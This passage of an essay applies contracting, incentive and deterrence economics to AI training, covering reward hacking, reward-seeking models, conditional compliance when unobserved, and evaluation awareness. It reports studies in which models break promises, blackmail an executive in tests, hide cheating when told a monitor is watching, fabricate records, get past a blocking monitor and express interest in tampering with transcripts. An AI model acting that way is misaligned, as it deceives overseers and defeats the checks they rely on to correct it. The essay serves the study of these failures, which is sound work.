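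LaCroix also argues that people have values before anyone hires them, whereas an AI system's only "values" are the objectives that developers program. A conflict between the system and its principal therefore comes from a mistake or gap in those objectives. This describes a chess program better than a language model, which draws on human characters and can have preferences that its developers' training doesn't obviously explain. *AI Revealed Preferences* found such preferences.

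### Why no reward covers everything

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is about the gaps in an objective. An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every possible action in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. One of its examples is a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

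Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that training rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Nobody can think of everything that might happen, and working out even the foreseeable cases takes time and money. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify whether a party had kept them, and some goals can't be used in a reward because nobody knows how to turn them into something a system can learn. People may also leave a gap in a contract on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more, much as developers release a system and revise its reward later.

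OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle around a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such failures "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, developers should look for the reward that does the least damage, rather than a perfect one.

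People get by with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps themselves. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from other AI researchers, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward. A removal worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. She knows that people don't want their vases broken, and that she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke one.

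That robot knew nothing about vases, but today's language models have learned from many stories about broken ones. A model asked whether the contract permits breaking the vase will probably give a sensible answer. The worker also has reasons to act on what she knows, though, while the reward may push the robot to act against what it knows. If walking around the vase adds three seconds and the robot is rewarded for each box, training will favour the route through the vase even if the robot can explain why people value vases.

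### Ten units of effort

Developers can measure some parts of a job much more easily than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply a result that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 about workers with several tasks. Suppose an AI agent has 10 units of effort to spend on a program. It spends *a* units on passing the tests, which the developer can measure, and *b* units on making the program correct in ways the tests don't cover. Both matter, and neither is any use without the other, so the program's value is:

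value = *a* × *b*, where *a* + *b* = 10

An even split is best and gives 5 × 5 = 25. But if the developer rewards only *a*, the highest reward comes from *a* = 10, which leaves *b* = 0 and makes the program worth nothing. Doubling the reward doesn't help, because any reward for *a* alone is highest at *a* = 10.

This is one way to understand reward hacking. It can happen when the reward covers one part of the job, another part competes for the same effort, and something pushes hard towards the reward, even if the agent has no hostility towards the developer or inclination to cheat and the developer chose a reasonable test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a car repair shop that pays its mechanics for each repair they complete. The mechanics then falsely tell customers that their cars need repairs, because the shop can count repairs but can't easily judge a diagnosis. Flattery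 fits the same pattern, with a user's approval as the measured task and honest criticism as the unmeasured one.

Holmström and Milgrom advise rewarding the measurable task less than you could. They give the example of paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving. This works only if teachers care somewhat about teaching well. To see why, suppose the agent in the earlier example cares about the program's value as much as the developer does, and also receives a reward *w* for each unit of effort on the tests. It will choose the *a* that maximizes *w* × *a* + *a* × *b*, which is *a* = 5 + *w*/2, up to the limit of 10.

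| Reward per unit of effort on tests | Effort on tests | Effort on unmeasured correctness | Value of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward does little harm here, but a large one ruins the program. In practice, an employer would usually pay something for the measurable task, because people might otherwise put in fewer than 10 units in total.

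A language model may have no love of good programs, but it does have habits from earlier training, and these can have a similar effect in the mathematics. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the standard formula for the result. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for an answer *y*, then:

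new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe a model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. With β = 1, using those values as the reward raises the chance of a neutral answer to only 23%. If the developer exaggerates the difference by rewarding the left-leaning answer at 0 and the neutral answer at 3, the chance rises to 69%, and the user's average satisfaction rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

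Economists would recognise the reasoning, because the best wage for a worker rarely equals the value of the work. The developer has to anticipate how the model will respond and choose the reward accordingly. Wang and colleagues treat this as a game in which the developer moves first and the model "best responds", although the model's response is just the output of the formula above. They used the idea to guide models as they write, without retraining them. With GPT-4 as the judge, their method on average won or tied against each rival more than 66% of the time.

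Exaggeration helps in this example because the reward measures what the user wants. If the reward measured only the tests, exaggerating it would move the agent further down the table. Wang and colleagues therefore capped the reward, which limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour, and this reduced reward hacking in their experiments. The cap is close to what Holmström and Milgrom recommend, so the remedy seems to transfer fairly well from teachers to language models. However, it will only protect good behaviour that the model already had.

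A principal could also reward the final result. In the example, a reward for *a* × *b* would lead to the even split. When the agent is a person, economists sometimes suggest selling them the business, because a miner who owns the mine keeps the gold and needs no bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose something similar for AI, such as rewarding a photo-tagging system partly for its effects on a social network's size, revenue and reputation. But these figures change slowly and for many reasons besides photo tags, so it would be hard to know which tags affected them. They also measure what is good for the company, and LaCroix would count the company as only one of the principals.

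### What counts as payment for a model?

The miner works hard because he knows about the bonus and wants the money. Training doesn't require an AI system to know about its reward or want it, so it resembles breeding dogs more than paying staff. A breeder who always keeps the calmest puppies will end up with calmer dogs, even though no puppy tried to be calm so that it would be kept.

A model could still learn to aim at the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model looks just like one that does what its developers intend. Similarly, a salesman who only wants his commission can look conscientious under a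 good commission scheme.

To tell such models apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They used training because a capable model may not believe claims in a prompt, or may recognise that it is being tested. When they did describe such a conflict in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and followed the user's preferences.

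They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. These are the percentages of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
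|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. It had also broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general, but this can't explain the gap between the two columns.

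The trend also appeared in coding style, which has no moral content. Across 14 coding evaluations, the researchers set the grader's supposed style preferences against those of users or developers, and the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When they set two other parties against each other, its behaviour changed comparatively little. Training on reward hacking had an even clearer effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. Rewarding only the measured half of a job may therefore teach a model to pay attention to who is measuring, as well as to neglect the other half.

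None of this shows that the models want reward the way a miner wants money. They could have a learned habit of working out what the grader likes and doing it. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a reward-seeking model treats approval as an end in itself or as a way to get something else. A mine owner wouldn't care whether a miner wants his bonus for rent or for gambling, because the miner works equally hard either way. But a model's reason for seeking approval could matter a great deal if the grader went away. A model that pleased graders only to avoid being modified would have no reason to keep behaving well once they could no longer modify it.

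The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, but did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, so it carries less weight than the original, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect.

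*Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind is reinforced at most about ten times, whereas the reward-seeking habit of asking what the grader will check could be reinforced in every round. In the model, this habit can overtake the tricks however rare it is at first, provided the training is diverse enough.

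This is a hypothesis from a toy model, and real training includes many other habits that work across tasks, such as reading the instructions carefully. In December 2026, van der Weij and others at several organisations proposed a way to measure what makes particular traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls the method Trait Selection Decomposition and presents it as a way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. It could help developers find and change the part of their training that encourages reward-seeking.

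A model might also learn to aim at something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning to reach, and argues that the same is true of several related goals. For example, a model might aim to be the version its developers decide to keep. A principal who thought only about reward would misjudge that model, like a manager who offers a bonus to an employee who is really worried about losing their job.

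### Offering an AI agent a deal

If a model already responds to what it believes about graders, developers might try offering it an explicit incentive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, which distinguishes describing a reward from giving one, gives four conditions for a real incentive. The principal must be able to set it, and the agent must be able to observe it before acting. It must depend on verified results, because otherwise the agent could earn it by claiming success. It must also change what the agent can do or gain. Extra computing time or wider permissions could qualify, but a promise of $1,000 to a model without a bank account does not.

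In an experiment with two models, 60 tasks and 240 runs, motivating words in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but cost 4.8 times as much. At that cost, even raising success to 100% increases successes per dollar only if the agent originally succeeded less than about 21% (1/4.8) of the time.

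The experiment supports giving agents better resources, but it is weak evidence that they respond to incentives. Better resources can improve an agent's work even if the prospect of earning them has no effect on its behaviour. They work as an incentive only if the agent acts differently now because good work will earn it more later. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* examined this only in a simulation, where cheating for reward fell from 33% to about 12%, but the simulated agents were programmed to respond to incentives. A real test would compare two groups of agents that remember earlier tasks. One group would earn computing time through verified success, and the other would receive the same amount regardless of results.

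*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tests how language models negotiate contracts and whether they keep them. In its simulation, a customer and a catering supplier agree terms, then spend several weeks making payments and deliveries while prices change and food spoils. When conditions were very uncertain, the models often agreed to poor terms. In one such setting, only three of nine pairs of models reached a contract that benefited both sides. The models also included clauses for things going wrong only when the prompt told them to, so they seem to write incomplete contracts, like people.

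The models often broke their contracts for extra profit, even when the other side was cooperating. They did so in 16% to 90% of episodes, and making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't stop them. When the researchers told the models not to break contracts, or described institutions that gave them a reason to comply, the models broke them in only 2.8% to 13.1% of episodes, but also made significantly less profit.

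This behaviour looks like that of the self-interested agent of economic theory, but the models were running a business whose profits the simulation had defined, and they may have broken contracts because they took profit to be the task. Nahum and colleagues found that promising a model $1,000 for an unrelated task didn't improve its work. Models seem to respond more to described money when earning it is part of the job. The effect of a simple instruction also suggests something other than greed, since a supplier who cheats for profit would seldom stop because someone asked. A company using such agents might try telling them to keep their agreements before it designs a system of bonuses. However, neither this simulation nor the experiment with resources involved real customers, and an instruction that works in a game may not keep working over months of actual trading.

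### Delegation without a wage or a way out

A model has no wage and no other job to go to, so a developer doesn't have to offer it anything to stop it leaving. The participation constraint therefore has almost no role. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a future case in which something like it would return. An AI system powerful enough to resist changes to its reward might need "buying out", as a contractor might when a client wants to change the plans halfway through. They call this speculative, and it also requires the system to care about its current reward.

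The incentive constraint also applies to AI systems, but in a different form. The miner has to find hard work more attractive than easy work, whereas in training the wanted behaviour has to score higher than the alternatives, whether or not the model finds it attractive. This reverses some practical advice about announcing rewards. The miner won't work harder for a bonus that the owner keeps secret, but he might work harder for a while if the owner promises a bonus and never pays it. A training reward affects the model without being announced, and a reward promised in a prompt has no lasting effect if it never enters the scoring.

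The multitask result holds even without a wage, because it requires only pressure to score well on an incomplete measure, and training applies plenty of that pressure. The pattern therefore transfers to AI systems, and so do the main remedies, which are to measure more of what matters and to reward less strongly what is easy to measure. The explanation transfers only in part, because the mechanic knows that the customer's car is fine and wants the extra money, while a model that games its tests may be acting only from a habit that scored well.

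Other results depend on the agent having something to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a highly capable AI system's willingness to ask for human input could signal its alignment, because a badly aligned system would lose more by being overruled. They add that such a system could ask only about decisions it didn't mind losing. They also describe a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which employees put less effort into gathering information if a well-informed boss might overrule them. Neither idea is much use for predicting the behaviour of a system that doesn't mind who makes the decision.

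Reward-seeking would make AI systems more like the agents economists assume, because a model's beliefs about its grader would then directly affect its behaviour. An employer dealing with such an agent would want to add checks and penalties, which work on people who weigh the risk of being caught. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary between kinds of task. The same model might follow ordinary habits of helpfulness in conversation but reason carefully about its grader when it writes code in a setting that resembles its training. Its developers would then need the economics of incentives to explain how it behaves when coding, and a theory of character to explain how it behaves in conversation.

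## Does the threat of being caught deter an AI system?

Deterrence works when people obey a rule because they fear the punishment for breaking it. It might also work on a reward-seeking model, because such a model could respond to the prospect of a penalty. But a penalty in training, like a reward, can change a model even if the model doesn't anticipate it. Theories of deterrence may therefore help developers design penalties even if the theories describe the model's motives badly.

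### Crime as a calculation

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as a choice like any other. On his account, a person commits an offence if it promises more than anything else they could do with the same time and resources. Criminals need not have unusual motives, because they may simply face different costs and benefits from other people. Suppose an offence brings a gain of *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and *f* is the punishment expressed in money. If *U* is the value that the person places on an outcome, the offence is worth:

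*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes to *Y* − *p* × *f*. If speeding is worth $20 to such a driver and the fine is $100, he will speed as long as the chance of getting caught is below 20%.

The authorities can deter speeding by catching more drivers or by raising the fine. If drivers are indifferent to risk, doubling their chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the fine. In Becker's model, certainty of detection matters more than severity only for offenders who like risk, though judges often say that it matters more in general. Catching people is also expensive because it takes police officers, judges and juries, whereas raising a fine costs little. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few and punish them very severely. Becker thought this saving might explain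 why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

AI developers face a similar temptation to raise the penalty instead of checking more carefully. Checking a model's work properly may take an expert several hours, while changing a penalty from −1 to −3 takes a few keystrokes.

### Why a heavier penalty can change nothing

Becker's driver faces a fixed chance of getting caught, but inspectors respond to incentives too. Tsebelis (1990) analysed crime as a game between offenders and police, and concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, a heavier penalty has no effect on crime once both sides have adjusted.

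*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to training. A solver model answers questions, and an auditor model decides which answers to send for a thorough check. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | The solver's extra benefit from a misaligned answer | 0.5 |
| *r*_A | The solver's reward if an audit finds its answer aligned, or if there is no audit | 1 |
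| *r*_M | The solver's reward if an audit finds its answer misaligned (a penalty if negative) | −1 |
| *r*_catch | The auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer | 1 |
| *r*_audit | The auditor's cost for each audit | 0.2 |
| *r*_fp | The auditor's extra cost for auditing an answer that was fine (a false positive) | 0.6 |

Ω stands for whatever makes a bad answer tempting. For example, earlier training may have rewarded a plausible guess more than an admission of ignorance. *p*_audit is the share of answers that the auditor checks, and *p*_align is the share of answers that are aligned.

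A misaligned answer gains the solver Ω, but an audit would cost it the difference between *r*_A and *r*_M. The gain and the average cost are equal when:

*p*_audit = Ω / (*r*_A − *r*_M) = 0.5 / 2 = 25%

An audit earns the auditor *r*_catch if the answer is misaligned, loses it *r*_fp if the answer is fine, and costs *r*_audit either way. The auditor breaks even when:

*p*_align = (*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp) = 0.8 / 1.6 = 50%

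No other combination can last. If the auditor checked more than a quarter of the answers, the solver would do best to behave every time. With nothing left to catch, the auditor would stop checking, and the solver would again gain from misaligned answers.

Suppose the developer raises the penalty from −1 to −3. Auditing halves, to 0.5 / 4 = 12.5%, but alignment stays at 50%, because the solver's penalty does not appear in the auditor's formula. Being caught now loses a misaligned solver twice as much reward, so half as many audits are enough to offset the gain from misalignment. To improve the solver's behaviour, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. With the penalty back at −1, raising *r*_catch from 1 to 3 brings alignment to 2.8 / 3.6, or about 78%, and leaves auditing at 25%. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls this the "strategic incentive effect":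 each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

The result depends on the auditor being able to audit less when penalties rise. If the developer held auditing at 25% and raised the penalty to −3, a misaligned answer would gain the solver 0.5 but lose it 1 on average, so the solver would do best never to give one. Heavier penalties may also deter people because people don't think the game through, as Rauhut and Junker (2009) argue in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. A thief who hears that sentences have doubled may stop stealing without working out that the police will now patrol less. Models in training don't reach the balance point immediately either, because each update changes them only slightly.

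Agarwal and colleagues point out that the solver and auditor won't generally settle at this balance. A developer would instead want a solver that behaves and an auditor that seldom has to check, but fixed rewards can't keep the models in that state, because misaligned answers become rewarding again as soon as the auditing stops. Agarwal and colleagues therefore vary the rewards during training.

They tested this on programming problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to. The auditor then either wrote one test it predicted the program would fail or let the program through. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards. After each round of training, it scored the results on separate problems, giving 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for an error the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, and −1 for an error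 the auditor missed. It then favoured the sets of rewards that had recently scored well.

Agarwal and colleagues call it a hallucination when the solver submits a wrong program. Over 80 rounds with varying rewards, hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of attempts. With two kinds of fixed reward, they ended at 59.8% and 60.8%, so the final rate was 52% lower with varying rewards than with the better fixed reward. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver trained with varying rewards submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% after training with a simple fixed reward for correctness. But it also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. The researchers ran each method only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

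The experiment supports varying the rewards, but it doesn't directly test deterrence. The controller kept switching between sets of rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a harsher penalty. A small model may also submit faulty code because it can't tell that the code is faulty. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, without suggesting that the model thinks about rewards. Their practical lesson, that developers should attend to the auditor's incentives as well as the solver's, doesn't depend on the model calculating like Becker's driver.

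### When a fine becomes a price

Becker's model also assumes that adding a punishment makes an act less attractive and changes nothing else about the choice. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case where this seems to have been false. At ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, some parents collected their children after closing time, so a teacher had to wait with the children. Six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late.

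Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. They averaged about 16 while the fine applied and about 19 in the four weeks after they dropped it. The four centres that never had a fine went from 10 to about 8. Parents knew that staff would notice a late pick-up, so a low chance of detection can't explain the increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as excluding the child, and then taken the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

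The finding may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in online surveys. Fines reduced how late people expected to be, and the researchers found no sign that a fine changed people's moral view of lateness. The surveys measured predictions rather than behaviour, but a field study of ten centres in one city is also a narrow basis for a rule about fines.

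A model that reads about a small penalty in its instructions might infer, as the parents may have done, that nothing worse will follow. The explanation based on kindness applies only if the model already follows a norm for reasons other than the penalty, which the penalty could then displace.

### The argument that training can teach only prices

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, September 2026) argues that reinforcement learning gives models only a penalty for breaking a norm. A fuller version, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, November 2026), sets out the argument premise by premise. Their main example is an AI agent that negotiates deals by email and must never disclose the contents of private messages.

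Alignment training rewards an agent for finishing tasks as well as for following rules. Since a reward is a number, the rule "never disclose private messages" becomes something like "disclosing private messages loses 5 points". An agent that discloses them in training to win a deal worth 6 points therefore gains a point overall, even if somebody notices every violation. A conscientious human negotiator, by contrast, doesn't treat a better deal as a reason to break a confidence at all, though she might break one to save somebody's life.

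Another premise is that training penalizes only detected violations. Reviewers read only some transcripts, automatic checks miss some kinds of violation, and much of what an agent does after release goes unscored. Baum and colleagues compare an agent that always complies with one that complies only where a violation would be detected.

| Does training register a leak? | Agent that always complies | Agent that complies conditionally | Which agent earns more reward? |
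|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret | Neither |
| No, although it scores the task | Keeps the secret and loses the deal | Leaks the secret and wins the deal | The conditional agent |
| No, because nobody scores the task | Keeps the secret | Leaks the secret when that pays | Neither |

Penalties can't favour an agent that always complies over one that complies only when it would otherwise be caught, because neither ever incurs a penalty. The reward for success can favour the conditional agent if training rewards finishing a task more than stopping or asking for help, which Baum and colleagues call goal pressure, and if some tasks can be finished only by breaking a rule unnoticed. This part of the argument is new, because the September paper left open which kind of agent training would produce.

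The last premise in this part of the argument is that deployed agents do most of their work unscored, can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation, and can sometimes choose a channel that is harder to check. They may also face larger temptations than any they met in training. Baum and colleagues conclude that training makes conditional compliance more likely than full compliance, and that no behavioural test can show that a particular model complies fully.

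An agent's score from cheating can depend heavily on whether it can predict detection. Suppose that training includes 1,000 tasks worth one point each, that 50 of them have no honest solution, and that reviewers would notice cheating on 40 of those 50. An agent that never cheats earns 950 points, and one that cheats only on the 10 tasks where reviewers wouldn't notice earns 960. An agent that can't tell the 40 from the 10 might cheat on all 50. It would earn 1,000 points before penalties, but a penalty of 5 points for each of the 40 noticed violations would reduce its total to 800.

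Unpredictable audits can therefore make full compliance the best policy in training. Baum and colleagues accept that random audits make detection harder to predict, but object that such audits deter cheating only when the expected penalty outweighs the gain. In this example, the expected penalty is 80% of 5, or 4 points, so an agent that weighed the two would still cheat for a gain of more than 4. That is a good reason not to rely on audits when the stakes are very high. But training favours conditional compliance only to the extent that models can predict detection, which researchers can measure.

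### Could honesty under observation carry over?

A model might behave well in unscored situations because of what it learned in scored ones. If training selects a character for the Assistant, as the persona selection model proposes, rewarding the model for keeping secrets under review may make it discreet in general. Bad behaviour can also generalise, as training on insecure code has made some models behave badly in unrelated situations.

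Baum and colleagues don't rule this out. They say that how a model behaves when nobody is scoring it depends on inductive bias, which is training's tendency to produce some policies rather than others that fit the data equally well. A preference for simple policies would favour full compliance, because an agent that always complies never has to work out who is watching. But models can already recognise tests, and a tendency to reuse existing abilities would favour conditional compliance. Because of goal pressure, the two policies also don't fit the data equally well. The difference in the example above was 10 points in 950, and nobody knows whether such a small advantage would outweigh a general disposition to be honest.

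The weakest premise is that norms reach a model only through reward. Models learn about promises and confidences from human text long before reinforcement learning begins, and developers also train them on documents that explain how they should behave. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that such training attaches no penalty to violations, so the argument about penalties doesn't apply to it. They also mention a promising report from Anthropic that later Claude models never blackmailed an executive in a test where Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. The later models had been trained on documents about their principles and stories about ethical AI. But Baum and colleagues argue that this result shows only how the models behave where someone would notice.

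Developers can change what an agent does by editing the rules it is given, without retraining it, which seems to give norms another way to influence its behaviour. Baum and colleagues similarly reply that training also determined how the model responds to rules, and that it may have learned to follow them only when doing so was rewarded. That is possible, but they don't show that it happened, and they accept that something like a real constraint could emerge inside a network. Their argument shows that reward doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire norms, which is a weaker claim than their subtitle's, that alignment training "cannot instill norms".

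### How models behave when they suspect a test

Models are getting better at recognising tests, where someone would notice a violation. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes a rise in evaluation awareness from 2% to 20.6%. Baum and colleagues cite a similar rise during reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

Models often behave better when they think they are in a test. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and others in which Claude Opus 4 first had to judge whether its situation was real. It blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it decided it was a test. Something else about those runs might have influenced both the judgement and the behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a note telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note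 greatly reduced the influence of the models' own values on answers that should have been neutral. People also tend to take more care when told they are taking a test.

Safety training is harder to assess when a model can recognise tests. Bronson Schoen and others trained OpenAI's o3 not to scheme, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while the share of cases in which its reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Baum and colleagues say that the improvement can't be cleanly separated from better recognition of tests, and recommend treating such gains as conditional until researchers rule this out. But a rise of about 2 percentage points in stated awareness could directly explain only a small part of a fall of nearly 13 points. Either the model often recognised tests without mentioning it, or most of the improvement had another cause.

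However, recognising a test doesn't reliably improve behaviour. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* (2026) describes three sets of tests in which Gemini could act unethically, for instance by inventing missing patient records before an audit. Gemini behaved hardly any better in the runs where its reasoning clearly treated the situation as artificial. Its behaviour depended on the kind of situation it thought it was in. It misbehaved less often when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation.

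Google DeepMind notes that these results don't show that Gemini's interpretation of a task caused its behaviour. Gemini sometimes called a scenario an ethics test and then falsified the data anyway. If the interpretation did matter, simple deterrence is a poor explanation for the difference in behaviour, because Gemini expected someone to see its answer whether it took the task for a puzzle or a safety test. It may have been doing what it thought each kind of test called for, as a reward-seeking model would.

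In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But in one case a model suspected a test, considered that refusing might be the correct answer, decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to finish, and carried out the unsafe instruction. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, also concludes that the model's awareness that it was in a simulation may have contributed to some of its unsanctioned actions. It adds that the model may have cited the simulation to justify actions that had another cause.

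Sometimes the threat of detection leads a model to hide its behaviour. Baum and colleagues cite work by Qi and others on a model deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating. It normally concealed its cheating in 4% of cases, but in 19% when told that an automatic classifier would review its transcripts. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Many of them believed that the scorer would check their transcripts, although this check had apparently never existed. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in tampering with the transcripts. Drivers also avoid detection when they brake for a speed camera and speed up afterwards, and a dummy camera works as well as a real one until they find out it is fake.

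### Can researchers test for unobserved behaviour?

Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can measure how a model behaves when it is unobserved. Hidden tests don't solve this, because a model that passes may have recognised the test. In their view, behavioural evidence can't provide even a rough estimate of unnoticed violations.

A model can respond only to the information it has, so if a test gives it the same information as real use, it should behave the same way in both. Researchers can't prove that a test is this realistic, but they can gather evidence about it. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) placed opportunities to scheme within coding tasks in Google's alignment research code. Gemini models seldom showed signs of recognising that they were being tested, and did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden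 goal. This is some evidence that models behave well when they think nobody is checking, but it is weaker evidence about future models that recognise tests more easily.

Researchers could strengthen the evidence by using steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test, then checking whether it still follows the rules. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) suggests that this will be difficult. The paper compares what models represent about being tested, what they write about it, and how steering changes their behaviour, and finds that these three measures can disagree. In the Olmo models, evaluation awareness was already present after pre-training, grew during training on example answers, and then stayed stable, while the effects of steering grew at every stage. A model may therefore represent a situation as a test without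 mentioning it, and steering that stops the model from mentioning the test may not remove the representation.

Baum and colleagues have other doubts about detectors. If researchers use observed behaviour to check that a detector works, it may still fail in the unobserved cases they care about. If they penalise what it finds, training will favour models that get past it. They could test the detector on models deliberately trained to comply conditionally, but a model that developed the habit on its own might represent it differently. These are good reasons not to treat a detector's results as proof. But a detector kept out of training could still add to the evidence from realistic tests, especially if its mistakes have different causes from theirs.

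### Taking the option away

Employers trust their staff partly because they can punish a breach later, but Baum and colleagues argue that a model has no lasting interests that punishment could affect. For rules that no ordinary gain should outweigh, such as confidentiality or not tampering with oversight, they recommend making violations impossible. The email agent could write freely to approved recipients, while a fixed program held every other message until a person approved it. The program would hold those messages even if the agent thought no one was watching or that a deal was valuable enough to justify breaking the rule.

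Companies already restrict which files their staff can open, but they can't stop an employee from repeating what she knows. Developers can control an AI agent's access more completely, so access restrictions may work better for AI systems than for people. But an agent could still paraphrase a secret in a message to an approved recipient, and detecting that requires judgement. If another model makes that judgement, the agent may find ways to evade it. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmotz and others in which a monitor blocked an operation that ten commercial agents needed for ordinary tasks. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers told it to continue, and nine of the ten got past the monitor at least once.

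Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes the opposite approach of giving an AI system a worldview in which someone is always watching. He concedes that belief in an observer isn't enough, because the system would behave well only as long as the belief lasted.

Developers can also reduce the temptation by rewarding agents for stopping when they have no legitimate way to finish. Baum and colleagues expect this to make violations rarer but not to eliminate them. Google DeepMind tested a milder version in a guessing game where Gemini had 15 attempts to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and could cheat by opening the file that contained it. Gemini cheated somewhat less when the prompt said it could give up and explain why, but it still cheated often. The prompt only gave it permission to stop, and an agent trained with rewards for finishing may need training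 that rewards stopping.

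## Can AI systems be socialised into norms?

Most people keep a friend's secret even when they could pass it on unnoticed, and few are thinking about a penalty. They learned the rule long ago and now feel it is their own. Sociologists call this kind of learning socialisation. If something like it worked on AI systems, developers would depend less on catching violations or making them impossible.

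### How people pick up norms

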